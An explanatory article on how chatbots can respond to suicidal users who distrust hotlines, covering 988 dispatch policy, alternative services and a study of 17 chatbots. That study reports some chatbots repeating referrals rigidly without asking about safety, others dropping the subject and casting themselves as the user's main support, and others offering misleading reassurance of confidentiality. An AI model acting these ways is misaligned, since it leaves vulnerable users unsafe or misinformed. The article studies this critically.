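Reflecting means saying back what the person seems to mean, so that they can correct it. If a woman writes that her doctor "just looked at the screen the whole time," the chatbot might answer, "You were telling him something frightening and he wasn't listening." This doesn't mean agreeing that all doctors are like that. A reflection is also a guess, and if it's wrong, the chatbot should accept the correction without explaining itself.

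To draw out a person's own reasons for getting help, a chatbot needs to ask a question that only they can answer, such as "What would you want to be different a month from now?" Someone who distrusts psychiatry may not want to see a psychiatrist but may badly want to sleep, keep a job or stop frightening their children. They may accept help with one of those.

The last habit is to ask what the person already knows, add the one missing fact, and ask what they make of it. The man who felt infantilized when a chatbot told him to see a doctor might not have felt that way if it had first asked what he already knew.

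These habits also make up for a weakness in barrier reduction. Asking "What would stop you?" invites people to list reasons not to call, and they may grow more convinced as they type. *The Technical Hypothesis of Motivational Interviewing* (Magill, Gaume and colleagues, 2014) combined studies that had coded what clients said in sessions. Clients who argued more against change tended to do worse later, although those who argued more in favor of it did no better. The first finding may only reflect how reluctant those clients already were. Still, after someone has given reasons not to call, it makes sense for a chatbot to ask about reasons to call.

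Ajmani and colleagues argue that turning to a chatbot in a crisis is itself a way of seeking help, even for people who are embarrassed about it. One clinician they interviewed said therapists should never take a client's showing up for granted. A chatbot can treat a message the same way by asking what made the person write today.

### Does arguing make things worse?

Miller, Benefield and Tonigan (1993), in *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Problem Drinking*, offered 42 problem drinkers a two-session checkup on their drinking. Some got a counselor who confronted them with the results, some got one who mostly listened, and others had to wait for their checkup. Clients resisted more when the counselor was confrontational. The more a counselor had confronted a client, the more that client was drinking a year later.

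That last result is a correlation, though people often cite it as proof that confrontation backfires. Counselors may have argued most with the clients who were least inclined to stop drinking. When the researchers compared the two randomly assigned styles, they found no overall difference in drinking. The study is therefore good evidence that arguing provokes resistance, but much weaker evidence that it changes what people do afterward.

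Later reviews offer qualified support for listening. *The Use of Confrontation in Addiction Treatment* (White and Miller, 2007) found no clinical trial in four decades of research that showed confrontational counseling to be effective, and several that showed harm. Confrontation was the main rival to Miller's own method, motivational interviewing, but readers can check the lack of successful trials without relying on his judgment. *A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing* (Lundahl, Kunz and colleagues, 2010) pooled 119 studies and found that the method worked slightly better than a waiting list or a leaflet, and about as well as other specific treatments.

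The case against arguing is therefore stronger than the case for motivational interviewing in particular. Most of this research is about alcohol, drugs and health habits, and the counselors were human. Bora and colleagues caution that motivational interviewing seems to suit adults who already acknowledge a problem and may not help people who are in crisis or deny their symptoms.

Motivational interviewing also carries a particular risk for people who have been coerced, because it is gentle but the counselor usually has a goal. Someone whom clinicians once talked into a "voluntary" admission may notice the technique and wonder where it is leading. The chatbot can state its goal: "I'd like you to have a person to talk to about this, and I'd like it to be somebody you choose."

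### When the fear is accurate

Koko's team built its menu around misconceptions that a few factual sentences could clear up. The Dutch researchers also set out to address concerns and misconceptions. This approach works for someone who believes that every call to a crisis line brings the police, but not for a woman who called and then found the police at her door, because she has no misconception to correct.

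If the chatbot tells her that such visits are rare, that may be accurate but still a bad answer, because it describes callers in general and she knows that a visit happened to her. She may take it to mean that her experience doesn't count, or that the chatbot is on the hotline's side. Neither trial measured whether people's fears came from their own experience. Some of the 42.5% of reluctant Koko users who didn't want the police called may have had the police at their door before, and nobody knows whether the message helped or insulted them.

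Crisis Line Facilitation, a one-session program that began in the US veterans' health system, is now being adapted for people with this kind of history. The counselor goes over a past suicidal crisis with the client, explains 988, discusses what would help or hinder a call, and then has the client make a practice call. In *Preparing an Intervention to Increase Engagement with the 988 Suicide and Crisis* (2026), Bornheimer, Lapidos and colleagues asked three clients and seven staff at a community mental health agency how to change the program for clients with schizophrenia and related disorders.

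Participants described clients who hesitate to reach out because of earlier encounters with police or because hospital staff have restrained them. One participant said that "those memories are strong." In response, Bornheimer and colleagues plan to train counselors to discuss bad experiences of treatment openly, suggest ways to keep a call more private, such as using a made-up name, and make clear that the decision to call is the client's alone.

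They also want counselors to say that calling 988 could protect a client's freedom by preventing a crisis that might otherwise lead to hospitalization. That is probably true for some people, but to someone who believes that a call put her in the hospital, it could sound naive or like a threat. A chatbot should leave that argument out unless the user raises it.

The ten people had only seen a presentation about the program, and nobody has yet tested the adapted version. But veterans in earlier versions reported that they felt more comfortable calling and made fewer suicide attempts. The practice call is worth borrowing. A chatbot can't sit beside someone while they dial, but it can help them prepare an opening line, such as "Before I say anything, what would make you send someone to my home?"

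When the harm was real, the chatbot can't honestly answer with reassurance. It can say what it doesn't know, what the person could decide for themselves next time, or which kinds of help don't involve what hurt them. Sometimes it will have no answer, and it should say so. If a hotline once sent the police to someone, the chatbot can admit that this might happen again and still ask what else they would consider.

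### The woman's reason

The woman in the invented example has told the chatbot that she has felt this way for months and that her thoughts have never gone further than wishing she wouldn't wake up. The chatbot already mentioned 988 in its first reply. Now it can ask why she wouldn't call a hotline again: "You said you'd never call a hotline again. Would you be willing to tell me what happened? It's fine to skip that."

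She writes that she called one late at night four years ago. The police came an hour later and took her to a psychiatric ward, where she stayed for six days. She never found out who had sent them.

A fitting reply might be, "You asked for help, and the police took you away. It makes sense that you don't want to call again. I can't promise it would go differently, because hotlines sometimes send police to people who don't want them. I can't send anyone to you from this chat. But you decided to tell me about this tonight. What were you hoping might change?"

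The reply doesn't say that the hotline sent the police, because neither she nor the chatbot can confirm it. It also doesn't defend the hotline or try to talk her into calling. Its statement about not sending anyone has to be true of that product. The reply ends with one question, about what she wants rather than what she refuses.

Suppose a user answers that she just wants to sleep through the night and stop dreading the morning. She has given her own reason for getting help, and it has nothing to do with hotlines. The chatbot can then ask, "Would it be OK if I mentioned one option that doesn't start with a hotline?"

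If she agrees, the chatbot might go on, "A family doctor can treat bad sleep and low mood at an ordinary appointment. A doctor who thought you were about to kill yourself could still send you for an evaluation, so you may want to ask at the start what would lead to that. How does that sound?"

She may say it sounds possible, or that she doesn't trust doctors either. The warning about an evaluation might put her off, but she has already asked for help once and it led to something nobody warned her about.

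## Choosing which help to suggest and describing it truthfully

The invented woman has so far received one suggestion, an appointment with a family doctor, which came with a warning. If she wants something else, the chatbot needs accurate information about what each kind of help involves and how likely it is to bring the police. In the United States, the usual first suggestion is the 988 crisis line, which is a good one for many people.

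### What happens when someone contacts 988

988 is a network of more than 200 independent crisis centers. GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by the US government's audit office, explains that 988 routes calls by the caller's approximate location, texts by the phone's area code, and online chats by a zip code the person types in. If no local counselor answers a call within about two minutes, or a text or chat within about five, a national backup center takes over.

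Local counselors know more about nearby services, but someone who moved from Ohio to Oregon and kept her old number may reach a counselor in Ohio when she texts 988. The government plans to start routing texts by approximate location by April 2027.

Counselors must ask everyone about suicide. According to *The Problem with 988*, by Leigh, Latty and colleagues, counselors ask whether the person has had suicidal thoughts in the past few days and whether they have done anything to harm themselves that day. If either answer is yes, counselors ask whether the person wants to die, whether they have a plan and could carry it out, and what might hold them back.

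988 uses the term "imminent risk" when a counselor thinks someone is likely to attempt suicide very soon. The counselor first tries to agree with the person on a way to stay safe, such as having a friend come over. If the person can't or won't take such a step, or an attempt has already begun, 988's policy requires the counselor to contact emergency services, even without the person's consent.

Counselors can't see exactly where a caller is, but they can ask a 911 dispatcher to try to locate the phone, as CBS News' *Will 988 call the police?* reported. Refusing to give an address makes a caller harder to find but doesn't guarantee that nobody will come.

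### How often help comes without consent

By the usual estimate, local crisis centers send emergency services without the caller's consent on about 1% of calls. That estimate comes from *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024), a paper by the research director of Vibrant Emotional Health, the nonprofit that ran the network. From October 2019 to September 2023, the local centers that reported such data answered 1,968,317 calls. They sent emergency services without consent on 16,402 of them (0.8%) and with consent on another 16,779. In about 5,600 more cases, responders could not find the person, and the records don't show whether that person had consented. Even if none of them had, the involuntary share would be 1.1%.

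The data are patchy, however. The number of local centers reporting fell from 92 to 20 over the period, and most of the calls came before the 988 number existed. Centers also differ widely in how often they send emergency services. In a 2007 sample of four, one sent them on 0.5% of calls and another on 8.5%, and a caller can't choose which center answers. The records also don't show how often the responders were police.

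In 2023 the official estimate was that fewer than 2% of contacts led to emergency services. Mad in America, a website critical of psychiatry, objected that counting all contacts hid the rate for suicidal callers. It reported that only about 20% of callers to the older lifeline had wanted to discuss suicidal feelings. The rest called about other troubles or wanted the name of a local service, and few of them were likely to be sent an ambulance.

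The same objection applies to Vibrant's later figure of about 1%. Suppose 1,000 calls lead to 10 involuntary rescues. If 200 of the calls concern suicide and all 10 rescues come from those, the rate for suicidal callers is 10 in 200, or 5%. Nobody has checked either assumption against recent calls.

Mad in America estimated 1 in 10 because it counted every dispatch of emergency services as involuntary, but Vibrant's later data show that the caller had agreed in at least 43% of dispatches. Some of that agreement may not have been voluntary, since Mad in America says some counselors reportedly tell callers that the police will come whether or not they give an address.

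The chance of an involuntary rescue also varies widely among suicidal callers. Centers reported about one involuntary rescue for every four calls at imminent risk, but this is only a rough guide because they recorded the two separately. The chance is probably well below 5% for someone who wishes she would not wake up but has no plan, and it is well above 5% for someone with the pills in front of him. A person who calls every week also faces that chance each time.

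Koko's figure of less than 1% would be too low for this network, where emergency services went out on about 2% of calls, counting voluntary dispatches.

### The argument over 988's policy

*The Problem with 988* is a 2024 report from Trans Lifeline, a hotline run by and for trans people. It draws on 210 survey responses and 26 interviews with people who had been through mental health crises. It mainly objects that 988 advertises itself as confidential without warning callers that it may send someone to their home. Interviewees described police violence, forced medication, lost jobs and stronger suicidal thoughts after unwanted rescues.

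The policy also affects callers who never have anyone sent to them. One interviewee starts every call by saying they aren't a danger, even when actively suicidal, so that the counselor won't call the police. They then have to sound distressed enough to keep the counselor on the line. A counselor who hears only this performance can't judge the danger or help much with it.

These accounts can't show how common such harm is, because people with bad experiences probably had the most reason to take part. Trans Lifeline also has a stake in the argument, because lines outside the 988 network can't get 988 funding. Its claim that the true rate of emergency dispatches is far higher than 2% is weak. It cites a survey in which states reported sending police on 3.6% of crisis calls on average, and on 17.3% in the highest state. But the survey mixed 988 centers with other crisis lines, and the median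 state reported 2.0%.

The complaint about secrecy is better supported. Leigh and colleagues asked the federal government for figures in July 2022 and again in June 2023. The partial reply they received in July 2024 included nothing about emergency interventions.

The 988 Lifeline defends involuntary rescue in *Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of* (2024). It argues that people who call a suicide line are usually still undecided about dying, that severe distress can keep them from seeing any other way out, and that drugs or psychosis may further impair their judgment. It also concedes that involuntary rescue can be traumatic and expensive, and can deter people from seeking help again. Since 2024, centers have had to look for local alternatives before calling 911.

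The strongest evidence for some kind of rescue policy comes from US crisis centers that lacked a firm one. Drapeau describes researchers who monitored calls to these centers in 2003 and 2004 and heard 33 suicide attempts in progress. Staff sent emergency services to only six of those callers, and in ten cases they started no rescue. In response, the lifeline wrote its rules on imminent risk.

That justifies sending an ambulance to someone who has taken an overdose. It is a much weaker reason to send one to someone who might act tomorrow, and nobody has compared similar callers with and without an involuntary rescue. Researchers would also have to count people who never call because they fear such a rescue, and who don't appear in any hotline's records.

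### Samaritans

Lifeline Australia has a policy much like 988's, but Samaritans, the main helpline in the United Kingdom and Ireland, gives callers more control. Under its confidentiality policy, adult callers generally decide whether they want an ambulance. Volunteers can call one without consent if the caller seems unable to make decisions, and the policy has other exceptions, including for children and vulnerable adults.

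Suppose a man tells a crisis line that he has taken pills and doesn't want anyone sent. A 988 counselor who can't change his mind must contact emergency services. A Samaritans volunteer could stay on the line and keep asking whether he wants help, and might not call emergency services until he agreed or became too confused to decide. More callers may be honest with a service that waits, but some may die because of the delay.

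Comparing American and British suicide rates won't show which policy is better, because guns account for more than half of American suicides and very few British ones, and the countries differ in many other ways. A chatbot can mislead users if it gives someone in London a warning written about 988, or someone in Chicago a reassurance written about Samaritans.

### Does 988 prevent suicides?

It probably does, at least among younger people. In April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and a Boston hospital published a study in *JAMA* that used death records from 1999 to mid-2022 to project how many people aged 15 to 34 would die by suicide if nothing changed. According to AJMC (2026), the study projected 39,901 deaths from July 2022 to December 2024, but 35,529 people died, which is 4,372 (11%) fewer.

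A projection can be wrong for reasons unrelated to a hotline, so the researchers looked for patterns that 988 would explain. *988 lifeline tied to 11% drop in youth suicide deaths* (Becker's Behavioral Health) reports that suicide deaths fell 18.2% in the ten states where answered calls had risen most. *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* (Shastri, 2026) reports that the reductions were smaller among people over 65, who use the line less, and that England had no similar drop.

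States that answered many more calls may have expanded other mental health care at the same time. England is an imperfect comparison because Samaritans had been taking calls there for decades. The study also can't separate the benefit of talking to a counselor from the effect of involuntary rescues, so it doesn't show that 988 needs its current policy to save lives.

Many people in groups with reason to distrust the police say they would use 988. For *Public Awareness and Perceptions of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline*, Aubel, Lund and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,531 California adults and described the service to them. Overall, 71.5% said they would be at least somewhat likely to contact it if they or someone they knew were in crisis, including 81.3% of Black respondents and 77.2% of LGBT+ respondents.

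People can be willing to use the 988 crisis line and still fear what might happen if they do. In *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises*, Ueda, Heflin and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,894 adults aged 18 to 50, 77% of whom were not white. Although 71.5% were willing to use 988, 87.1% had at least one concern about it. About half worried that police would come, and about half worried that they would get a bill.

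In Ueda and colleagues' survey, the people who most need 988, those who had thought about suicide in the past year, were less willing to use it than the others (58.1% compared with 73.8%). Both surveys also asked about helping "someone you know", and a person might well call for a friend but never for herself. Still, the surveys are one more reason not to withhold 988 because of a user's race or sexuality.

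### What a chatbot can say about 988

If a user asks what would happen on a call, an honest answer might be: "It's free, and a counselor will ask whether you're thinking about suicide. Usually nobody gets sent. Emergency services came without the person's consent on about 1 call in 100, according to incomplete figures through 2023. That's more likely if the counselor thinks you might act on those thoughts soon. They can't see exactly where you are, but they can ask 911 to look for you."

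A chatbot should avoid several promises that sound harmless:

- **"It's completely confidential."** Counselors can pass information to 911.
- **"They only send someone if you're in the middle of an attempt."** The policy also covers people whom a counselor expects to act soon.
- **"Text them instead, and nobody can come."** The same policy applies to texts and chats.
- **"Ask for an ambulance and you won't see the police."** Police often arrive with the ambulance and check the scene before the crew approaches, according to Scaffidi, Reuland and colleagues (2026), in *Voices from the Field*.
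- **"It won't cost anything."** The call is free, but an ambulance or a hospital may send a bill.

Explaining the policy could teach people to lie to counselors, but frightened callers like the one Leigh and colleagues interviewed have already worked out what to hide. The chatbot can explain the policy without coaching anyone to deny suicidal thoughts. It might suggest an accurate opening, such as "I'm having suicidal thoughts, I'm not planning to act on them tonight, and I'd like to talk."

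A chatbot can leave all of this out of its first reply to someone who has shown no fear of 988. For most users, the useful fact is that they can talk to someone now. In Aubel and colleagues' survey, 250 people rated what would matter in deciding whether to call. Being able to speak to a counselor immediately ranked highest, with 79% calling it very important.

### Peer-run lines and houses

Fewer than half of US hotline centers belonged to the 988 network in 2024, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026). The others include lines staffed by peers, meaning people who have been through something similar. Many are "warmlines", for people who want to talk before things become an emergency. Some, including Trans Lifeline, don't send emergency services without the caller's consent.

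The evidence for warmlines is encouraging but limited. *Sustaining Recovery Through the Night* (Dalgin, Maline and Driscoll, 2011) surveyed 480 callers to a peer-run warmline, who reported feeling less isolated and using crisis services less. The survey had no comparison group, and callers who disliked the line had probably stopped calling it. Many warmlines close overnight, and some call 911 when they think a caller is in danger. A chatbot should check a warmline's hours and 911 policy before recommending it to someone who is afraid of having emergency services sent to them.

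A peer respite is a house where someone in distress can stay for a few nights with peer staff and leave when they like. The best evidence comes from a similar but more intensive service. In *A Randomized Trial of a Mental Health Consumer-Managed Alternative to Civil Commitment* (2008), Greenfield, Stoneking and colleagues studied 393 adults in California who faced involuntary hospitalization. After screening, they randomly assigned some to a locked psychiatric facility and the rest to an unlocked house run by people who had used mental health services. Those in the house had greater improvement in symptoms and were much more satisfied.

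This result is remarkable because clinicians had been ready to lock these people up, but it comes from one program, and some patients were excluded beforehand. Croft and İsvan (2015), in *Impact of the 2nd Story Peer Respite Program*, matched 139 guests of an actual peer respite with 139 similar people and found that the guests' odds of later using a hospital or emergency service were about 70% lower. But people who choose a respite may already be more determined to avoid hospitals, and matching can't fully correct for that.

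The larger problem is that the country has only a few dozen peer respites, so most users won't have one in their city. Some respites have a waiting list or won't take a person who has nowhere else to live.

### Crisis teams without police

Mobile crisis teams go to the person, and many consist of a mental health worker and a medic. KFF reports that 34 states said in 2024 that such teams were available statewide, but a team may not arrive within the hour. Some teams work alongside police, and others call police if they feel unsafe.

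Denver's STAR program sends a clinician and a paramedic to some 911 calls. In *A Community Response Approach to Mental Health and Substance Abuse Crises Reduced Crime* (2022), Dee and Pyne compared parts of the city with and without the program and found that reports of the minor offenses it targeted fell by 34%. That suggests a city can send fewer officers to these calls without more disorder. The study didn't measure whether the people in crisis got better or whether fewer of them were hospitalized.

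Some therapists already look for alternatives to calling the police. In *I'm Going to Do Everything I Can*, Cooke, Komoski and Jordan (2026) surveyed 92 US therapists and interviewed eight who were queer and had a low opinion of the police. These eight decided case by case whom to involve. They turned first to mobile crisis teams, friends or parents, and one used her professional contacts to arrange hospital admissions directly.

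Not all of them ruled out 911. One, called Elizabeth in the study, tries to avoid it but accepts that "you do what you have to do" when a client is about to leave and shoot themselves. Another, Willow, has never recommended 911 and prefers to send people to an emergency room, even if they have to wait three hours for someone trained in mental health.

Willow's plan avoids the police but may still lead to detention, because doctors often decide in emergency rooms whether to hold someone. A chatbot should find out whether the user fears police or detention before suggesting it. The study had no information on how clients fared, and all eight therapists interviewed were white, so it offers ideas to try but little evidence that they work.

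### Doctors, clinics and company at the appointment

Someone with a worrying lump needs a doctor, not just a peer line, and the choice of doctor can matter a good deal. For *Does Diversity Matter for Health?* (2019), Alsan, Garrick and Graziani recruited Black men around Oakland, California, mostly from barbershops, and offered them a free checkup. More than 600 came, and the researchers randomly assigned each man to a Black doctor or a white or Asian one.

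Each man first saw a photograph of his doctor and chose which screening tests he wanted. The doctor's race made almost no difference to these first choices. The men then met their doctors and could change their minds. Those with Black doctors became about 50% more likely than the others to accept a diabetes test and about 70% more likely to accept a cholesterol test, both of which required a blood sample. The effect was largest among men who distrusted the medical system.

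The photograph alone changed little, so the difference probably arose in the conversation. The men told Black doctors more about their health, and those doctors wrote more notes. The experiment had only 14 doctors, so a few especially good or bad communicators could have influenced the result. The tests were also routine, so the experiment doesn't show that a Black man with chest pain should wait for a Black doctor.

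A chatbot also shouldn't steer someone toward a doctor of a particular race based on a guess about the user's race. It can ask every user, "Is there anything about a doctor that would make this easier?" Someone who wants a Black doctor, a woman or a doctor used to treating trans patients can then say so, and the chatbot can help look for one.

For people put off by cost, community health centers are often the most practical suggestion. Federally funded centers must treat patients even if they can't pay, and they base fees on income. They can also treat depression. *Collaborative Care for Depression and Anxiety Problems* (Archer, Bower and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 79 randomized trials in which a case manager kept in touch with patients and worked with their doctor. These patients improved more than those who received usual care. Not every clinic offers this kind of care, and the trials didn't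 focus on people who distrusted medicine, so a chatbot can more safely say "they'll see you even if you can't pay" than "you'll feel comfortable there".

A frightened patient can also bring someone to an appointment. Wolff and Roter (2011), in *Family Presence in Routine Medical Visits*, combined observational studies and found that visits with a companion lasted longer and that clinicians gave more medical information. Accompanied patients were also sicker, which could explain part of the difference. But the suggestion has little downside, and a companion, unlike a chatbot, can say "she told you it's been six weeks" when the doctor changes the subject. Some hospitals also have patient advocates, but a chatbot should mention that they usually work for the hospital.

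### A friend, a relative or a Trusted Contact

For many users, the best person to suggest is someone they already know. *Association of the Youth-Nominated Support Team Intervention for Suicidal Adolescents With Mortality* (King, Arango and colleagues, 2019) followed up a trial of 448 teenagers who had been in a psychiatric hospital because of suicide risk. Half had chosen up to four adults to support them. The program trained these adults and phoned them regularly for three months. Eleven to 14 years later, two of the teenagers in that group had died, compared with 13 of the others.

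Three months of phone calls seem unlikely to have prevented so many deaths, and with numbers this small, chance could have exaggerated the effect. The adults also had professional help, which a sister who gets a text at midnight does not. But a chatbot can copy one part of this approach by letting the user choose the person.

It should also ask how that person reacts when frightened. Friends and relatives requested nearly half of the psychiatric evaluations in the Pennsylvania study, and a relative may also call 988. Drapeau reports that at 163 centers in mid-2021, emergency services became involved in 48.2% of calls about another person whom the counselor judged to be at imminent risk. A user can prevent some of this by telling her sister, "I'm not in danger tonight, and please talk to me before you call anyone."

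OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature sets up this kind of arrangement in advance. The contact must be an adult and has a week to accept. Before any notice goes out, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation. OpenAI says it aims to have trained staff review each case in under an hour, which is too slow for someone who has already taken an overdose.

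The experts NPR consulted saw some promise in the feature. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, said people in her peer support groups had wanted a way to choose someone while they were thinking clearly. Holly Wilcox thought OpenAI should ideally offer it to everybody before any emergency. But a spokesperson said ChatGPT "may" suggest it to people already in distress, who are less able to go through the steps. OpenAI reported "good adoption" without giving numbers.

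Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, doubted that the feature would reach people who have never told anyone. Such people often believe they are a burden, and a chatbot may not be able to talk them out of that. She also pointed out that a trained clinician helps patients work out whom to name.

People who fear the police have another reason to be careful, because a worried contact can call 911. The notice doesn't include the conversation, so the contact won't know that the user fears a welfare check unless she has told them. Once she sets up the feature, ChatGPT can no longer truthfully tell her that nobody will hear about what she types.

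### Offering a choice

Suppose the warning about an evaluation has put the invented woman off seeing a doctor alone. She mentions that she talks to her sister on Sundays. The chatbot has already given her the number for 988, and nothing suggests that she is in immediate danger, so it might reply:

"Here are three possibilities, and you can turn them all down. You could call your sister tonight and tell her you've been low, without going into everything. You could call a peer-run line, open until ten, which says it won't send anyone unless you agree. It's still a phone line, so it may be too close to what you've ruled out. Or you could see a doctor with your sister in the room. Do any of those seem possible?"

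Each option requires something different of her. She could call her sister without dealing with any service, or call the peer line without her family knowing. The doctor can treat her sleep problems. The chatbot leaves out a peer respite because the nearest one is 300 miles away, and it admits the peer line's drawback before she has to point it out.

A therapist in Cooke and colleagues' study described giving clients a choice so that they feel they have options "even if they don't have that many". That seems especially suitable for someone whom police once took to a hospital against her will. No trial has tested whether a chatbot that offers two or three options gets more people to use one. Offering ten, though, would leave an exhausted person to sort through them.

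If she picks her sister, the chatbot can help her start the conversation. In what crisis workers call a "warm handoff", the first worker asks permission, explains the situation to the next one and stays on the line until that person has taken over. A chatbot usually can't join the call, but it can help her write two lines to read aloud. She should decide what to include.

### Services that are closed, far away or imaginary

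Even a well-chosen service can't help if its number doesn't work. From September 2022 until the government ended the option in July 2025, young LGBTQ+ people could press 3 on 988 to reach specially trained counselors. KFF reports that this option had accounted for 10% of all contacts. A chatbot with older information about 988 could have told a gay teenager to press 3 after the option had ended.

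A chatbot could now make the opposite mistake and say the line is closed after it has reopened. *LGBTQ+ Youth Crisis Line Is Coming Back Without Trevor Project* (Wise, 2026) reported in August that the option would return this fall without the nonprofit that had helped pioneer it. A chatbot can't tell from its training whether the line has reopened, so it needs to check when someone asks.

CAHOOTS, the best-known crisis team without police, stopped serving Eugene, Oregon, in April 2025. It had sent medics and crisis workers to calls there for more than three decades. Articles praising it are still online, and a model that relied on them could easily recommend it to someone in Eugene who is afraid of the police, which might leave that person with nobody to call but 911.

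Chatbots also make mistakes about facts their own makers have published. When NPR's producer asked ChatGPT's voice mode about Trusted Contact, it suggested that she might be thinking of another app, and corrected itself only when the reporter insisted. A user in distress is unlikely to argue with a chatbot about what it can do, and she can't tell whether a warmline it suggests is real until she calls.

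Nobody seems to have measured how much harm it does when a chatbot gives out a phone number that no longer works. But a user who distrusts services may have spent an hour working up to the call, and hearing that the number is out of service would reinforce the belief that asking for help is pointless. It would also make the chatbot's next suggestion harder to believe.

Developers can prevent most of this by having the chatbot suggest services from a directory that people keep up to date, instead of from the model's memory. For each service, the directory should list the hours, area, cost, age limits and policy on calling the police, with the date someone last checked them. The chatbot can then avoid suggesting a warmline that closes at ten to someone who needs help at midnight, or a free clinic 90 miles away to someone without a car.

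When the chatbot can't check whether a service is still running, it should say so and offer to help find out: "I think there's a peer line in your state, but I can't confirm that it's still running. Shall we look at its website before you call?" It should also give the user something it is sure of in the meantime, because they may not try a second number if the first one fails.

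## Responding when the user says no

Suppose the woman in the example answers the chatbot's three suggestions with "No to all of those. I'd rather just talk to you." Chatbots differ far more in how they respond to that than in their first replies.

### Why refusal is normal

Even people who have just left a hospital or called a crisis line often don't take up the next offer of help. *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* (Homan, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) reports that 35% of patients attend a follow-up appointment within a week of leaving the hospital, and 55% within a month. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* describes a study of 654 callers whom the older US lifeline had referred to health care. When researchers interviewed them about two weeks later, 41.9% had followed through.

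Some of the reasons were practical. Callers with health insurance followed through more often than those without it (59.6% versus 35.6%), and callers already in treatment did so more often than those who were not (76.7% versus 26.1%).

People with suicidal thoughts also tend to be reluctant to seek help, a pattern called help negation. In *Help-Negation and Suicidal Ideation*, Wilson and Deane (2010) surveyed 302 Australian university students. Those with stronger suicidal thoughts were less inclined to ask friends, family or professionals for help, and more inclined to ask nobody. Depression made the pattern stronger. *Social comparison of mental health deliberate self injury and help negation* (2023) notes that researchers have found help negation in both patients and non-patients, and that hopelessness, shame, earlier experiences of help and fears about treatment don't fully explain it.

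The student survey can't show whether suicidal thinking or not seeking help comes first, since people who never ask for help may become more suicidal as a result. The pattern didn't appear among the lifeline callers, whose depression and suicide risk didn't predict whether they followed through. But they had all already called for help, so that sample left out the most reluctant people.

A refusal can reflect a symptom, a practical problem or a sound judgment about a service. *Predictors of not wanting to seek help or information for suicide thoughts*, based on a Norwegian survey, found that people who would tell nobody if they were depressed were less likely to want help. The paper suggests that some of them may have asked for help before, received none and concluded that asking is futile.

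### What 17 chatbots did

The October 2026 audit by Nepal and colleagues is the first to test systematically what chatbots do after a refusal. Almost every first reply contained a referral, which the scripted user turned down. The user kept declining, up to ten times, as long as the chatbot kept recommending outside help, with lines such as "Talking to someone else isn't going to fix this." After the first reply without a referral, or the tenth refusal, the user asked to change the subject and talked about medieval history.

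Chatbots kept suggesting outside help through an average of anywhere from 0.01 refusals (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5) to 9.94 (Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash). Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. Across all chatbots, 27.4% of conversations still contained a referral after the tenth refusal.

Which chatbot the user was talking to mattered much more than the danger they described. Chatbots kept suggesting outside help through an average of 3.01 refusals from users who wished to be dead and 4.27 from users who said they intended to kill themselves. But after the change of subject, they returned to the referral in 68.4% of conversations that had begun with an intention to die, compared with 40.0% of those that had begun with a passive wish.

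Five of the chatbots show how differently the same refusals can go:

| Chatbot | Replies to refusals that urged outside help | Replies to refusals that asked about safety | Conversations where a referral came up after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9% | 2.0% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.5% | 97.0% | 89.3% |
| ChatGPT default model | 43.1% | 98.4% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19.2% | 83.5% | 1.3% |
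| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6% | 100.0% | 76.0% |

Persistence is a crude measure because the script moved on after a single reply without a referral. A chatbot that paused to ask a question scored the same as one that had stopped suggesting help altogether. A low score is therefore a bad sign only if the chatbot doesn't return to the subject later. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both score low, but Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned outside help again in three-quarters of its conversations, while DeepSeek V4 Pro almost never did.

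Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to get help, only 173 (2.0%) asked what stood in the way. Some replies guessed at a worry and answered it, for instance by saying that help is free and confidential, but Nepal and colleagues didn't count this as asking. For the invented woman, that reassurance would be worse than saying nothing, because 988 can share what she says with emergency services.

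Chatbots that stopped referring users to outside help sooner also presented themselves more often as the user's source of support. The correlation between continued referral and this behavior was −0.80, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. The script may have encouraged this, since in one refusal the user says "you're the only one I can actually talk to," but the correlation was nearly as strong in replies to the first refusal alone, before that line appeared. However, the sample has only 17 chatbots, and all four Claude models are at the same end of the rankings, so a few companies' house styles could explain much of the correlation.

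In all five pairs of older and newer versions, the newer one persisted less. Persistence fell by about half in OpenAI's two pairs and slightly in Gemini Flash, which started near the maximum. The two Claude pairs started so low that they could barely fall. Nepal and colleagues can't say why persistence dropped. The drop would be welcome if the newer models had replaced repetition with better questions, but in four of the five pairs, the newer model didn't ask about barriers more often than the older one.

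The simulated user had no history and never gave fear or past harm as a reason for refusing. The audit therefore can't show how a chatbot responds when someone says that their last call brought the police. The chatbot might give a better reply or the same hotline number. The audit also tested the models without the extra instructions and safety features that companies add to their apps.

### Repeating the number and dropping the subject

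Repeating 988 after every refusal keeps the number available to a person who can still change her mind. But the invented woman has explained that police took her away after she called a hotline. By the third repetition, she has good reason to think that nothing she says will change the reply, and she may stop telling the chatbot things. If it also doesn't ask about her safety, as Gemini 3.7 Flash didn't, it won't learn that she has got worse.

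Dropping the subject when the user says no feels much kinder, but it becomes a problem if the chatbot never raises outside help again. In one test conversation, the user said no thanks and Claude Opus 5 replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere," and also asked about the user's safety. Someone who expects to be handed over to the authorities would probably be relieved to read that. But a chatbot that never returns to the subject has accepted one bad service as a reason to do without any, and the user is left alone with something that can't check on them in person.

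Nepal and colleagues suggest borrowing from gatekeeper training, which prepares people such as teachers to help someone who may be suicidal. In the best-known program, Question, Persuade, Refer, gatekeepers ask the person directly about suicide, persuade them to accept help and connect them to it. Persuading includes finding out what keeps the person from accepting help and trying to address it, which chatbots nearly always failed to do. Gatekeepers are also supposed to lead the person to help rather than provide it themselves.

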